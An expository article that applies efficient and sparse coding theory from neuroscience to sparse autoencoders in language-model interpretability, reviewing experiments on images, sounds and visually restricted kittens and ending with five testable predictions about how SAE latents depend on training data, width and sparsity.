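# What efficient coding theory predicts about sparse autoencoder features and their dependence on training data

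## Efficient coding, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model stores its working state as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and a single number in that list seldom stands for anything a person could name. An SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands or millions. Many of these directions are easy to interpret. For example, one may be present when the text is in Arabic script, and another when it is a DNA sequence. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, SAEs have become a standard first step in analyzing a model.

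In the 1990s neuroscientists used sparse coding, the method behind SAEs, to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Sparse coding grew out of a 1961 hypothesis that sensory systems code their usual inputs economically, so the best code depends on what those inputs are. If the same holds for SAEs, the directions they learn should change with the text that researchers run through the model, the number of directions allowed to be active at once, and the total number of directions. This bears on whether the directions are variables the model itself computes with or products of the data and the method, a question still open in most individual cases.

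### Barlow's hypothesis

The physiologist Horace Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, asked what sensory relays are for. These are the stages, from the retina to the cortex, at which nerve fibres pass signals to other neurons. He considered three answers and gave most space to the third, that relays recode sensory messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information.

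Redundancy here is a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If message j arrives with probability Pⱼ, the average information per message is H = −Σⱼ Pⱼ log Pⱼ. A channel's capacity C is the greatest rate at which it can carry information. For messages of average duration T, redundancy is 1 − H/(CT), the fraction of the capacity that the messages leave unused. In Barlow's simplified nerve, an impulse is either present or absent in each short interval, and a relay can vary only the average number of impulses. Reducing redundancy then means using fewer impulses on average, which the relay does by assigning outputs with few impulses to common inputs and outputs with many impulses to rare ones.

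His example has two incoming fibres, A and B, both mostly silent, where B hardly ever fires without A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neither fires in 80% of intervals, both fire in 10%, A fires alone in 9% and B fires alone in 1%. Passing the signals on unchanged takes an average of 0.30 impulses per interval. The relay could instead use silence for the most common input, an impulse in both outgoing fibres for the rarest (B alone), and a single impulse for each of the other two. This lowers the average to 0.21, and the code is still reversible. One of the outgoing fibres now fires exactly when A and B differ. What that fibre signals depends on the statistics of the input, and with other frequencies the relay would have used a different code.

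One of Barlow's predictions was that the type of transformation should change with the probabilities of the stimuli passing through it. In *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) pointed out that a code that is optimal for one collection of inputs need not be optimal for another. To test the efficient coding hypothesis, researchers therefore have to complete it by stating which environment shapes the system and over what timescale.

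Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow withdrew his emphasis on compression and on saving neurons. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has roughly a billion neurons, so capacity seems to grow along the pathway. He still thought the brain economises on *active* neurons, with only a few of a very large population firing at any moment. An SAE similarly has many features, only a few of which are active on any given input.

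### From sparse coding to the SAE

Barlow's relay loses little or no information. When a code is allowed to lose information, its rate trades off against its distortion. The rate is the number of bits needed to send the code, and the distortion is the error in the receiver's reconstruction. Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that keeps the average distortion within a chosen limit. Simoncelli and Olshausen warn against confusing this trade-off with efficient coding, which does not consider accuracy, although sparse coding explicitly does.

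In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from the assumption that a patch of an image is a weighted sum of elements from a learned set. Write I(p) for the brightness at pixel p, φᵢ for the i-th element (itself a small image) and aᵢ for its weight in this particular patch. Their method minimises

E = Σₚ [ I(p) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(p) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

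The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, S is a function that penalizes activity, σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Three forms of S, including the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), gave similar results. All three penalize activity spread over many weights more than the same amount of activity concentrated in a few. Learning alternates between finding the best weights for each image with the elements held fixed and adjusting the elements slightly to reduce the average sum of the two terms. After training on photographs of natural scenes, the elements resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

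The set may hold more elements than the input has dimensions, a case the two returned to in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). The elements then overlap, so many combinations would reproduce the same image, and the sparsity term favors those that use few elements. Olshausen and Field point out that one can read S as a prior belief about how the weights are distributed, provided the weights are statistically independent. That assumption matters later because concepts in text are often far from independent.

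An SAE has nearly the same objective with an activation vector in place of the image. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, brought to language models at the AI company Anthropic, up to a detail in how the offsets enter, it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + c

loss = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ]

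Here x is the activation vector, with n entries, and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector z has one entry for each of the SAE's m units, which are called latents, and m is the SAE's width. W is an m × n matrix in which each row holds the weights one latent uses to detect something in x, and b holds one threshold-like offset per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents can be exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each activity zᵢ by a fixed direction dᵢ, called the latent's atom, and adds the results to a constant vector c. The atoms together form the dictionary. Because no zᵢ is negative, the penalty Σᵢ zᵢ is the sum of absolute values, known as the L1 norm. Training adjusts W, b, c and the atoms together by gradient descent.

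Every atom has length one, because otherwise the model could lower the sparsity penalty without making its activity any sparser. If an atom became ten times longer and its activity ten times smaller, the reconstruction would stay the same, but the penalty on that latent would drop by nine tenths. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, normalise the atoms for this reason.

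The L1 penalty penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so it pushes activities below their accurate values. TopK, an alternative to the penalty, avoids this by keeping the k largest entries of Wx + b on each input and setting the rest to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two further variants. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

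Sparse coding and the SAE differ most in how they find the activities. Olshausen and Field solve a new optimisation problem for each image, whereas an SAE computes the activities in one pass through W and the ReLU. O'Neill and Klindt prove that such an encoder cannot always find the best sparse code, even where a unique one exists and a slower method would recover it. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately chosen the weaker encoder because it scales to billions of activations, and because they worried that a stronger solver might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

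*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) makes the link to rate and distortion explicit for SAEs. A sender and a receiver share the trained SAE in advance. The sender transmits only z, and the receiver runs the decoder. Distortion is the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and rate is the average number of non-zero entries in z, called L0.

This rate counts active latents rather than bits. Identifying one latent among 4,096 takes 12 bits and identifying one among 131,072 takes 17, yet either adds one to L0. The rate also excludes the bits needed to describe the shared dictionary. A wider SAE can therefore hold more specialised latents without raising the rate, which is part of the reason general latents split into specific ones as width grows. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure in bits, but found that the total information of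 a run generally failed to track how interpretable its latents seemed.

### One vector, two codes

Suppose a model represents "text in French" along the first axis of a two-dimensional space and "legal text" along the second. A French contract gives the activation x = (3, 4). One dictionary has an atom for each concept, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second dictionary contains the atom (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one and points in the direction of x. In this example, λ = 1 and the offsets are zero.

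| | Two atoms, one per concept | One aligned atom |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| L0 (rate) | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 7 | 5 |
| Squared error (distortion) | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost | 7 | 5 |

Both codes reproduce the vector exactly, but the one using the aligned atom is sparser by either measure. Training would stop short of exact reconstruction because the penalty pushes activities down. With this penalty, the best activity for the aligned atom is 4.5, for a total loss of 4.75, and the best activities for the pair are 2.5 and 3.5, for a total loss of 6.5. A person would probably prefer the pair, since it identifies the two concepts, but nothing in the loss reflects that preference.

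Whether the aligned atom belongs in the dictionary depends on how common French contracts are. Consider a TopK SAE with two atoms and k = 1, so that it can use only one atom per input. With one atom per concept, the SAE codes plain French (3, 0) and plain legal text (0, 4) perfectly, but it keeps only the larger component of a French contract, which gives a squared error of 9. If the aligned atom replaces the legal atom, the SAE codes both the contract and plain French perfectly. It then codes plain legal text using the aligned atom with an activity of 3.2, which gives a squared error of 5.76. The second dictionary therefore has the lower average error when French contracts are more than 0.64 times as common as legal text in other languages. Which dictionary is better can thus change with the mix of texts, even though the model and its two concept directions stay the same.

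### Superposition

The example had two concepts and two dimensions. Researchers turned to SAEs because they suspect that real models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, which means they represent a mixture of concepts. The proposed cause is superposition, in which the network fits in more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

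Shi and colleagues show how this can work with two features stored in a single number. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store the difference h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then reads the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads the second. Both readings are correct unless both features are on, when h is 0 and both appear to be off. At p = 0.01 that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readings account for about 99% of each feature's variance. At p = 0.3 they account for only 57%. A purely linear reading never accounts for more than half the variance, however rare the features are. So superposition needs sparse features and a nonlinearity to reduce the interference between them. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss of small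 autoencoders like those Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition in 2022. The bounds are tight when the features are very sparse.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though their directions do not overlap.

Researchers hope that each activation is a sum of a few features from a very large set, and that an SAE can recover that set. Principal component analysis cannot, because it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary can contain more, and the theory of compressed sensing shows that a sparse list of numbers can often be recovered from far fewer measurements than its length. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a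 layer of 512 neurons. In the run they studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, one latent fired mainly on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) but 81% of those on which the latent was active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

We would expect that result if the SAE had undone superposition, but it does not prove that it had. Shi and colleagues note that extra width supplies candidate directions without showing that they are the model's own. Recovering the model's features also requires each feature to be a single direction, which may not hold, since some models appear to represent days of the week and months of the year as circles in a plane. Recovery also requires identifiability, meaning that the data and the objective determine one dictionary up to the order of its atoms, but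 different dictionaries can sometimes reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Three meanings of "the data"

Simoncelli and Olshausen require researchers to specify which environment shapes the code. This is harder for an SAE than for an eye, because "the data" can mean three things.

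"Training data" can mean the corpus the language model was trained on. The small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. The corpus determines the model's weights, and through them which features the model has.

It can also mean the SAE's training data, the text that researchers run through the finished model to collect activations. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations. The model's weights no longer change at this stage, and researchers can choose any text, including text quite unlike the corpus.

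The SAE receives only the resulting activations, whose distribution depends on the model, the layer and the chosen text. The SAE's loss is averaged only over this distribution. Suppose a model has learned a feature for Arabic script, and someone trains an SAE on text without any Arabic. Wherever the feature is inactive, it adds nothing to the reconstruction error, so using an atom to represent it would not reduce the loss, even though the model still has the feature.

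When a latent changes between two SAEs, the cause could be the model or the text used to train the SAEs. Separating these causes requires holding one fixed and varying the other. If an SAE is trained on text from the model's own training corpus, either could explain a match between its latents and that corpus.

### Where the comparison with vision is weak

Olshausen and Field coded photographs of the natural world, and the structure they found, mainly edges, existed before any visual system coded it. Activations, by contrast, are the output of a network whose training has already arranged them to serve its predictions, possibly by packing features into superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes two nested coding problems. The network's layer compresses its input, and distortion is measured by how much performance on the task worsens. The SAE then codes the compressed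 result, with squared error in the activations as its measure of distortion. The features that let the SAE code activations efficiently therefore need not be units of the network's own code.

Brains and SAEs also face different constraints. The encyclopedia article *Natural Images*, by Graham and Field, distinguishes representational efficiency, which concerns statistical dependence between neurons, from metabolic efficiency. Impulses in the cortex use a great deal of energy, and an animal that codes the wrong things may starve or be slow to notice a predator. Barlow came to think that the best code depends enormously on its use, and that a heavily compressed code would harm a brain by making it hard to count how often a particular thing occurs, and so to learn from it. An SAE has no comparable energy constraint, and its code doesn't serve an animal's survival or learning. A researcher chooses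 its sparsity penalty, and training an SAE on a model doesn't change how the model runs.

An ordinary SAE's training objective ignores how the model uses its activations, and this affects what the latents represent. Squared error gives weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, even if those directions matter little to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues report a case in which 593 of an ordinary SAE's latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token of a text barely changed the model's output. When training also took account of that output, the resulting SAE had two latents in the cluster.

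Efficient coding is a hypothesis about brains that recordings from neurons could count against, but it describes the SAE objective by construction, because people wrote the loss as reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. Showing that an SAE codes its inputs efficiently is therefore not a discovery about the model. It remains open how close training gets to the minimum of that loss (in very wide SAEs, without countermeasures, as many as 90% of latents have stopped firing altogether) and which dictionary minimizes it for a given distribution of activations. Minimizing the loss also does not show that the dictionary's atoms are variables the model uses. Bricken and colleagues noted at the outset that, because an SAE trains on activations alone, its latents could in principle reflect structure in the data that is irrelevant to what the network does.

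## What changes a sparse code learned from images and sounds

Atoms learned from photographs resemble cells in the primary visual cortex, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the input shapes the code, because much of a cell's selectivity exists before an animal first opens its eyes. Researchers have obtained stronger evidence by varying the images, the number of atoms, the sparsity and the learning algorithm one at a time, and their results lead to definite predictions for SAEs.

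### Changing what an animal sees

A cell's receptive field is the region of the view it responds to and the pattern of light and dark that drives it best. For a simple cell in the primary visual cortex, that pattern is an edge or bar at one position and one angle. Most simple cells in a normal cat are binocular, meaning either eye can drive them. Since the 1960s, physiologists have raised kittens with altered vision and then recorded from these cells. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, asked whether sparse coding would reproduce their findings. They chose six kinds of rearing whose effects several laboratories broadly agree on.

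| Rearing | What the animal saw | Main change in its cells | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | One orientation, in both eyes | More cells for that orientation, more binocular cells | Both changes, with sharper tuning to that orientation |
| Orthogonal | Horizontal in one eye, vertical in the other | Fewer binocular cells; each eye's cells favour its own orientation | Same pattern; units driven by one eye rise from 17% to 31% |
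| Monocular | One eye covered | Nearly all cells respond only to the open eye | No unit prefers the covered eye |
| Alternating | One eye covered at a time, in turn | Few binocular cells, equal shares for the two eyes | 89% of units driven by one eye, in equal shares |
| Partial monocular | One eye covered most of the time | The covered eye regains its share, but few cells are binocular | Substantial recovery with 10% binocular input, equal shares with 40% |
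| Strabismic (squinting) | Eyes pointing in different directions | Normal range of orientations, few binocular cells | 2% of units in the most binocular of seven classes |

Hunt and colleagues cut 100,000 pairs of patches from eighteen stereo photographs and altered them to imitate each kind of rearing. To imitate a covered eye, they blurred its patches until almost no contrast remained, and to imitate a squint, they chose each eye's viewpoint independently. They trained three models on the patches, 25 times per condition with different random seeds. The first, independent component analysis (ICA), finds at most as many directions as the data has dimensions and makes the activities along them as statistically independent as it can. The second, k-means clustering, sorts the patches into groups and keeps the average of each group. The third, a product of experts, gives each patch a probability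 by multiplying one factor per unit, and each factor favours activities that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The last column of the table comes from the product of experts, but all three models reproduced the direction of the changes in all six conditions.

The sizes of the changes are harder to compare because the animal studies report different values. After stripe rearing, Sengpiel and colleagues found about 60% more cortical area devoted to the experienced orientation. Tanaka and colleagues, whose kittens wore goggles, found three to six times the normal share. In the models, the size of the effect depended on how strongly the filter suppressed the other orientations, which may explain why the laboratories got different numbers. Because the strength of the filter is a free parameter, the models predict the direction of the change more firmly than its size. After orthogonal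 rearing, 31% of the model's units were monocular, compared with 53% of cells in one of the animal studies.

Rare inputs had more influence than their frequency would suggest. In the partial monocular condition, making 10% of the patches binocular was enough for many units to respond to the covered eye again. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the objective heavily penalises codes that need many active units to represent some inputs, so even a small number of such inputs can cause units to specialise in them. The recovery was much weaker with ICA, which had half as many units as the other two models. A model with fewer units is more likely to use all of them for the majority of inputs. The size of the dictionary, as well as the data, therefore seems to affect whether an uncommon input gets its own atoms.

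The kind of structure in the input also matters. Hunt and colleagues mixed natural scenes with noise in which most pixels were near zero and a few were extreme. When this sparse noise made up half the input, the receptive fields shrank to a few pixels, and traces of the effect remained even when natural scenes made up 90%. Equal amounts of Gaussian or uniform noise, which lack such extremes, had much less effect. A sparse code appears to give most weight to inputs it can describe with few units. Hunt and colleagues offered these results as a prediction for animals raised on computer-generated images.

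A tenth of the training patches in the stripe and orthogonal conditions were ordinary images, and without them oriented responses almost disappeared from the models. Hunt and colleagues suggest that these images might stand in for structure the brain has before the eyes open, though nobody had established this. The models also left out the cortex's feedback, attention and spontaneous activity. Their agreement with animals is evidence that a sparse code adapts to its input, but it does not show that the cortex learns by any of these three algorithms.

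### More units, and narrower ones

If most inputs fall within a narrow range, a sparse code should assign extra units to that range, and the units should become more selective, so that slightly different inputs still activate different units. Hsu and Dayan (2007) predicted this for orientation from a sparse coding model. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* (Sasaki, Kimura and colleagues, 2015) reported a test in kittens that wore goggles from about three weeks of age. The goggles passed almost only vertical structure. The team imaged the cortex and, when the animals were at least nine weeks old, recorded from single cells in three goggled cats and three normal ones.

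In the example that Sasaki and colleagues describe, orientations within 22.5 degrees of vertical occupied 69% of the cortical surface, though they make up only a quarter of the possible range. Tuning width, the range of angles over which a cell gives at least half its maximum response, also changed. It averaged 27.6 degrees for cells that preferred vertical and 52.6 degrees for the rest, compared with 40.5 degrees in normal cats. So cells that preferred the common orientation were both more numerous and more sharply tuned than the rest. The sharply tuned cells also had longer receptive fields, which explains much of their selectivity, because a long bar stops matching a long field after a small tilt.

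The theory also fits the finding that goggled cats had fewer cells for oblique angles (17) than for horizontal ones (27), although oblique angles are closer to the vertical lines the cats saw. A broadly tuned oblique cell would respond weakly to vertical lines, adding activity to a code that already has plenty of cells for them. Cells tuned close to vertical are also the most likely to shift their preference towards it.

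The model predicted that vertical cells and other cells would differ in the fineness of the stripes they prefer, but Sasaki and colleagues found no significant difference. Sengpiel's group had also reported no sharpening. Their kittens spent three to five hours a day in striped cylinders and the rest in the dark, a milder treatment that left about 35% of the cortex devoted to the experienced orientation. Sasaki and colleagues point out that sparse coding predicts different effects for different proportions of restricted input, which is a reasonable explanation, though they offered it after the results were known.

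Training on different sounds also changes the learned code, and this can be shown without rearing animals. Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, used ICA to learn filters from different classes of recording. Animal vocalisations produced filters resembling a Fourier transform, with long waves each confined to a narrow band of frequencies. Environmental sounds such as snapping twigs produced shorter, wavelet-like filters, which locate an event more precisely in time. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the sounds. Filters for speech resembled the tuning of fibres in the auditory nerve, but the recordings were all in American English. Stilp and Assgari (2015) therefore repeated the comparison with speech in 14 languages and reported that the results extended Lewicki's. An SAE trained on a single corpus has the same limitation as Lewicki's speech filters.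 It may fit that corpus well, but researchers cannot tell from that how well it would fit another.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Early sparse codes for images had at most about twice as many atoms as the input had dimensions. Nearly all their atoms resembled Gabor functions, which look like a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out from the centre. To see whether this would hold for larger dictionaries, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, trained dictionaries with 2.5, 5 and 10 times as many atoms as dimensions. At each size, they set the sparsity so that 10%, 5% or 1% of the atoms were active on an average patch.

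A reference dictionary of 100 atoms, one per dimension, formed a single cluster of Gabor-like shapes. The cluster broke up as either the size or the sparsity increased. At tenfold size and 1% activity, the 1,024 atoms fell into three families: long ridges, round blobs at several scales, and gratings that cover much of the patch. The ridges suit edges and contours. The blobs may describe corners, junctions and the ends of lines, which a small dictionary can represent only by combining several edges.

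A blob overlaps a lot with an edge that runs through it, so a simple filter shaped like the blob would respond to the edge. In the sparse code, the blob atom is usually inactive because a ridge atom describes the edge better, and using both would increase the sparsity penalty. What an atom represents therefore depends on the other atoms in the dictionary.

Accuracy varied across the grid of experiments. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 27 decibels, where the error is about 0.2% of the signal's power, down to about 3 decibels, where it is nearly half. Reporting activity as a percentage of atoms also makes differences in L0, the number of active atoms, harder to see. With a tenfold dictionary, 10% activity means about 100 active atoms, as many as the input has dimensions, and 1% means about ten.

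Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, compared dictionaries of different sizes at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. New types of atom again appeared as the dictionary approached tenfold size, and the larger dictionaries needed a lower L1 norm to reach the same accuracy. Their activities, ranked from largest to smallest, also fell more steeply. The larger dictionaries were only modestly better at removing noise from images.

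A larger dictionary can almost always encode data more efficiently at the same accuracy, because it can contain every atom of a smaller one and use the others only where they help. This gain is therefore little evidence that the extra atoms correspond to anything in the world. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, used a criterion that penalizes extra atoms. They treated sparse coding as a statistical model of images and asked how probable the images are under it, averaged over all possible settings of the atoms. This average, called the marginal likelihood, falls when a model has more freedom than the data justify.

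Berkes and colleagues started with 108 candidate atoms for image patches of 36 dimensions and used a method that shrinks unneeded atoms to zero. At each of 20 sparsity levels, it kept between 1 and 1.3 times as many atoms as dimensions, or at most about 47. The preferred models were extremely sparse, but sparsity was only weakly linked to the number of atoms. On artificial data, the method recovered the true number of atoms up to twice the number of dimensions. Beyond that it began to underestimate, but its estimates were still far higher than any it gave for natural images. The researchers concluded that highly overcomplete models of this type may be overfitting.

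Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the activities follow a Student-t distribution. At its sparsest settings, this distribution allows extremely large values that real images may never produce, and a different assumption could favour a different size. In *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008) put the number of neurons in the primary visual cortex at 100 to 300 times the number of its inputs, far above the ratio of 1.3.

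Olshausen's results and those of Berkes and colleagues are compatible because they answer different questions. Olshausen measured how efficiently a given dictionary describes images, whereas Berkes and colleagues used the marginal likelihood, which also penalises the freedom to choose the dictionary. An SAE's loss, like Olshausen's measure, does not include this penalty, so expanding an SAE to a million latents can lower its loss even if the activations do not contain a million separate things.

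### Changing the sparsity

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, distinguish soft sparseness, which limits average activity, from hard sparseness, which limits the number of active neurons. Earlier models used soft sparseness and produced localised, oriented receptive fields, but not the full variety of shapes that physiologists record in the cortex. Rehn and Sommer's model uses hard sparseness, and its receptive fields matched the distribution of shapes in cats and monkeys, including some that are not simple edges.

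Among SAEs, the L1 penalty is likewise soft and TopK is hard, so they might learn different atoms from the same activations. But an L1 penalty can also produce varied atoms. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland used one and obtained blobs and gratings by making the dictionary larger or the code sparser. The strength of the constraint can have effects like those of its form, and a comparison between L1 and TopK that ignores L0 would not separate the two.

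In the 2009 grid, atoms change shape as fewer of them are allowed to be active, even when the dictionary size is fixed. Part of this change must come from greater error, because a code with fewer active atoms and the same dictionary size is generally less accurate. No experiment can vary sparsity while holding both dictionary size and accuracy fixed. This limitation hardly matters for the atoms themselves, because a researcher who lowers the limit on active atoms gets different atoms as well as fewer active ones.

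In recordings from young ferrets watching films, activity in the visual cortex became less sparse as the animals matured. This at first looked like a problem for sparse coding, because one would expect a network to become sparser as it learns a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, trained a network of spiking model neurons from two starting points. Activity became less sparse during training when the network started with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, and sparser when it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. After long training, the two networks had very similar sparseness and receptive fields, and both sets of fields agreed well with recordings from monkeys. The direction of change during learning is therefore weak evidence about whether the final code is sparse.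 In this case the images and the network's settings determined the final fields, and the starting point had little lasting effect.

### One edge at many positions

Most atoms in a dictionary learned from photographs are versions of one edge detector, repeated at many positions, scales and angles (Bergstra, Courville and Bengio, 2011, *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*). An ordinary dictionary cannot represent an edge as a copy of another edge shifted two pixels to the left, so it has to store the shifted edge as a separate atom.

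To measure how inefficient this repetition is, they built a version of sparse coding that learns one filter and generates all its atoms by stretching, rotating and shifting that filter. They trained it and ordinary sparse coding on 5,000 small colour photographs, giving each method 500 to 4,000 atoms. On new images, the single-filter version often reached the same error with about half as many active coefficients, and a hundred training images were more than enough for it to learn its edge-shaped filter. They chose transformations that suit photographs, so the comparison does not show that a similar reduction is possible for other kinds of data.

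Another defect of the largest ordinary dictionaries was that many of their atoms were copies of whole training images. Five thousand images were too few for thousands of atoms of 1,024 pixels each. Hunt and colleagues found no effect of training-set size on orientation selectivity, but they used 100,000 smaller patches, reduced to 150 dimensions. A dictionary describes what its inputs have in common when it has enough data for its size, but can memorise them otherwise.

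Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland removed near-copies in a different way, by joining atoms into pairs in a second model. Each pair had one number for the strength of a feature and another, the phase, for where the feature lay between the two atoms. After training on nature films, each pair represented a single feature that could slide, so a moving edge changed the phase smoothly while the strength stayed nearly constant. In both studies, changing the form of the code made many copies unnecessary, which suggests that the copies come from the form of ordinary sparse coding rather than from the images.

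Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with every angle equally common, and that an SAE may use one atom per input. An input at angle δ from the nearest atom has squared error sin²δ. With N evenly spaced atoms, the average error is about π²/(3N²), or 0.05 for eight atoms and 0.013 for sixteen, so adding another copy always reduces the error. If the SAE may use two atoms per input, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. The number of copies therefore depends on the sparsity setting, even when the activations are the same.

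When some inputs are more common than others, the best code spaces atoms more closely around the common ones. Suppose inputs in one half of the circle are eight times as common as inputs in the other half, and each input is again coded with one atom. With twelve atoms, putting six in each half gives an average error of about 0.023. The best division puts eight in the common half and four in the rare half, which lowers the error to about 0.017. The common half gets twice as many atoms, each covering half the angle, which is the pattern Sasaki and colleagues saw in their goggled cats. For a one-dimensional range like this one, the density of atoms grows only as the cube root of the frequency. If SAEs behave in the same way, multiplying the amount of legal text in the training data by eight should perhaps only double the number of legal atoms.

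### How much an oriented code saves

So far, the learned codes have changed roughly as the theory predicts. Whether oriented edges make a code much more efficient is a separate question. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) compared the oriented filters that ICA learns with several alternatives on the same photographs. One alternative was principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Another was random whitening, which removes the same correlations and then rotates the result at random, so its filters have no particular shape.

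The first measure was redundancy, the statistical dependence left between the outputs. In colour images, random whitening removed 4.07 bits per output relative to raw pixels, and ICA removed only 0.13 bits more, an advantage of about 3%. In grey images, ICA's advantage was about 2%. ICA did worse than PCA when measured by rate and distortion, needing up to one bit more per output for the same error.

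Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a model with only two parameters that treats every direction in the whitened data alike. Rotating the filters makes no difference to this model, so their shape cannot matter. Yet it described the images better than ICA did, with 1.67 bits per output for colour images compared with 1.78 for ICA. The independent sources that ICA assumes are evidently a poor description of photographs.

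Earlier studies had reported larger gains of 15 to 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the colour result, even though they used the same dataset, and they published their code. They noted that a 3% gain might still matter, since the higher-order structure of a texture can change what a person sees in it. But patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural to them than patches from random whitening.

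Several replies to Eichhorn and colleagues concern what their study measured. They used linear filters, and no more of them than the input had dimensions, whereas Olshausen and Field allowed more atoms and chose the activities by a nonlinear competition. Eichhorn and colleagues accepted that richer models might do better, but noted that early tests of overcomplete codes had found no advantage in rate and distortion. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* argues that where neurons are plentiful, as in the cortex, one can judge efficiency by how few of them are active, which is a different measure from redundancy. Doi and Lewicki (2004), in *Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set*, observe that removing all redundancy is a mistake if the units are noisy, because a receiver needs redundancy to correct for the noise.

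In *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, Sinz and Bethge (2008) tried a richer model that added contrast gain control, which scales the responses to a patch according to their overall size, as cells early in the visual system do. This removed considerably more redundancy than oriented filters had, and orientation contributed less than 2%. Yet oriented edges appeared again when they let the filters adapt from a random start.

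The two studies suggest that a learning procedure, such as SAE training, can reliably arrive at one kind of dictionary even when others would do nearly as well. The 3% figure does not apply to SAEs, because their loss measures activity and reconstruction error rather than dependence between outputs. The concern still applies, because if many dictionaries have almost the same loss, small differences in the data, the penalty or the optimiser could determine which one is learned. Consistent results would then not show that the activations have only one good description.

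### Five predictions for SAEs

The experiments on images, sounds and animals lead to five predictions about SAEs trained on one frozen model. Confirming these predictions would not show whether the atoms are features of that model.

1. Common inputs get more atoms, and narrower ones. If researchers increase the share of one kind of text while keeping width and L0 fixed, more latents should represent it, and each should respond to a smaller part of it. The prediction fails if the number and selectivity of those latents stay the same when the researchers measure both SAEs on the same test text. A less than proportional increase would not count against it.

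2. Larger dictionaries give sparser codes at equal error, and new kinds of atom. If L0 fails to fall as width grows at matched error, the first half fails, although poor training would be a likely culprit. The second half is riskier. It fails if wide SAEs contain only finer versions of the atoms in narrow ones, with nothing comparable to the blobs and gratings that joined the edges.

3. The sparsity setting changes what the atoms represent as well as how many are active. To refute this, it would be enough to train SAEs of equal width on the same activations at very different values of L0 and find the same atoms, apart from the differences that a new random seed produces anyway.

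4. Many near-copies cover anything that varies continuously. For a quantity such as a date or a position in a line of text, neighbouring latents should respond to neighbouring values, and wider SAEs should divide the range more finely. The prediction fails if a few latents represent the whole range through their strength of activity and their number stays constant as width grows, at an L0 low enough to make copies worthwhile.

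5. The result follows the data more than the algorithm. Different sparse methods trained on the same activations should agree with one another more closely than a single method agrees with itself across two different bodies of text. The opposite ordering, at matched width and L0, would refute this. Of the five it has the narrowest support, since Hunt and colleagues compared only three algorithms, and the one with fewer units already departed from the others when the input that mattered was rare.

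## Why an optimal dictionary splits and absorbs features

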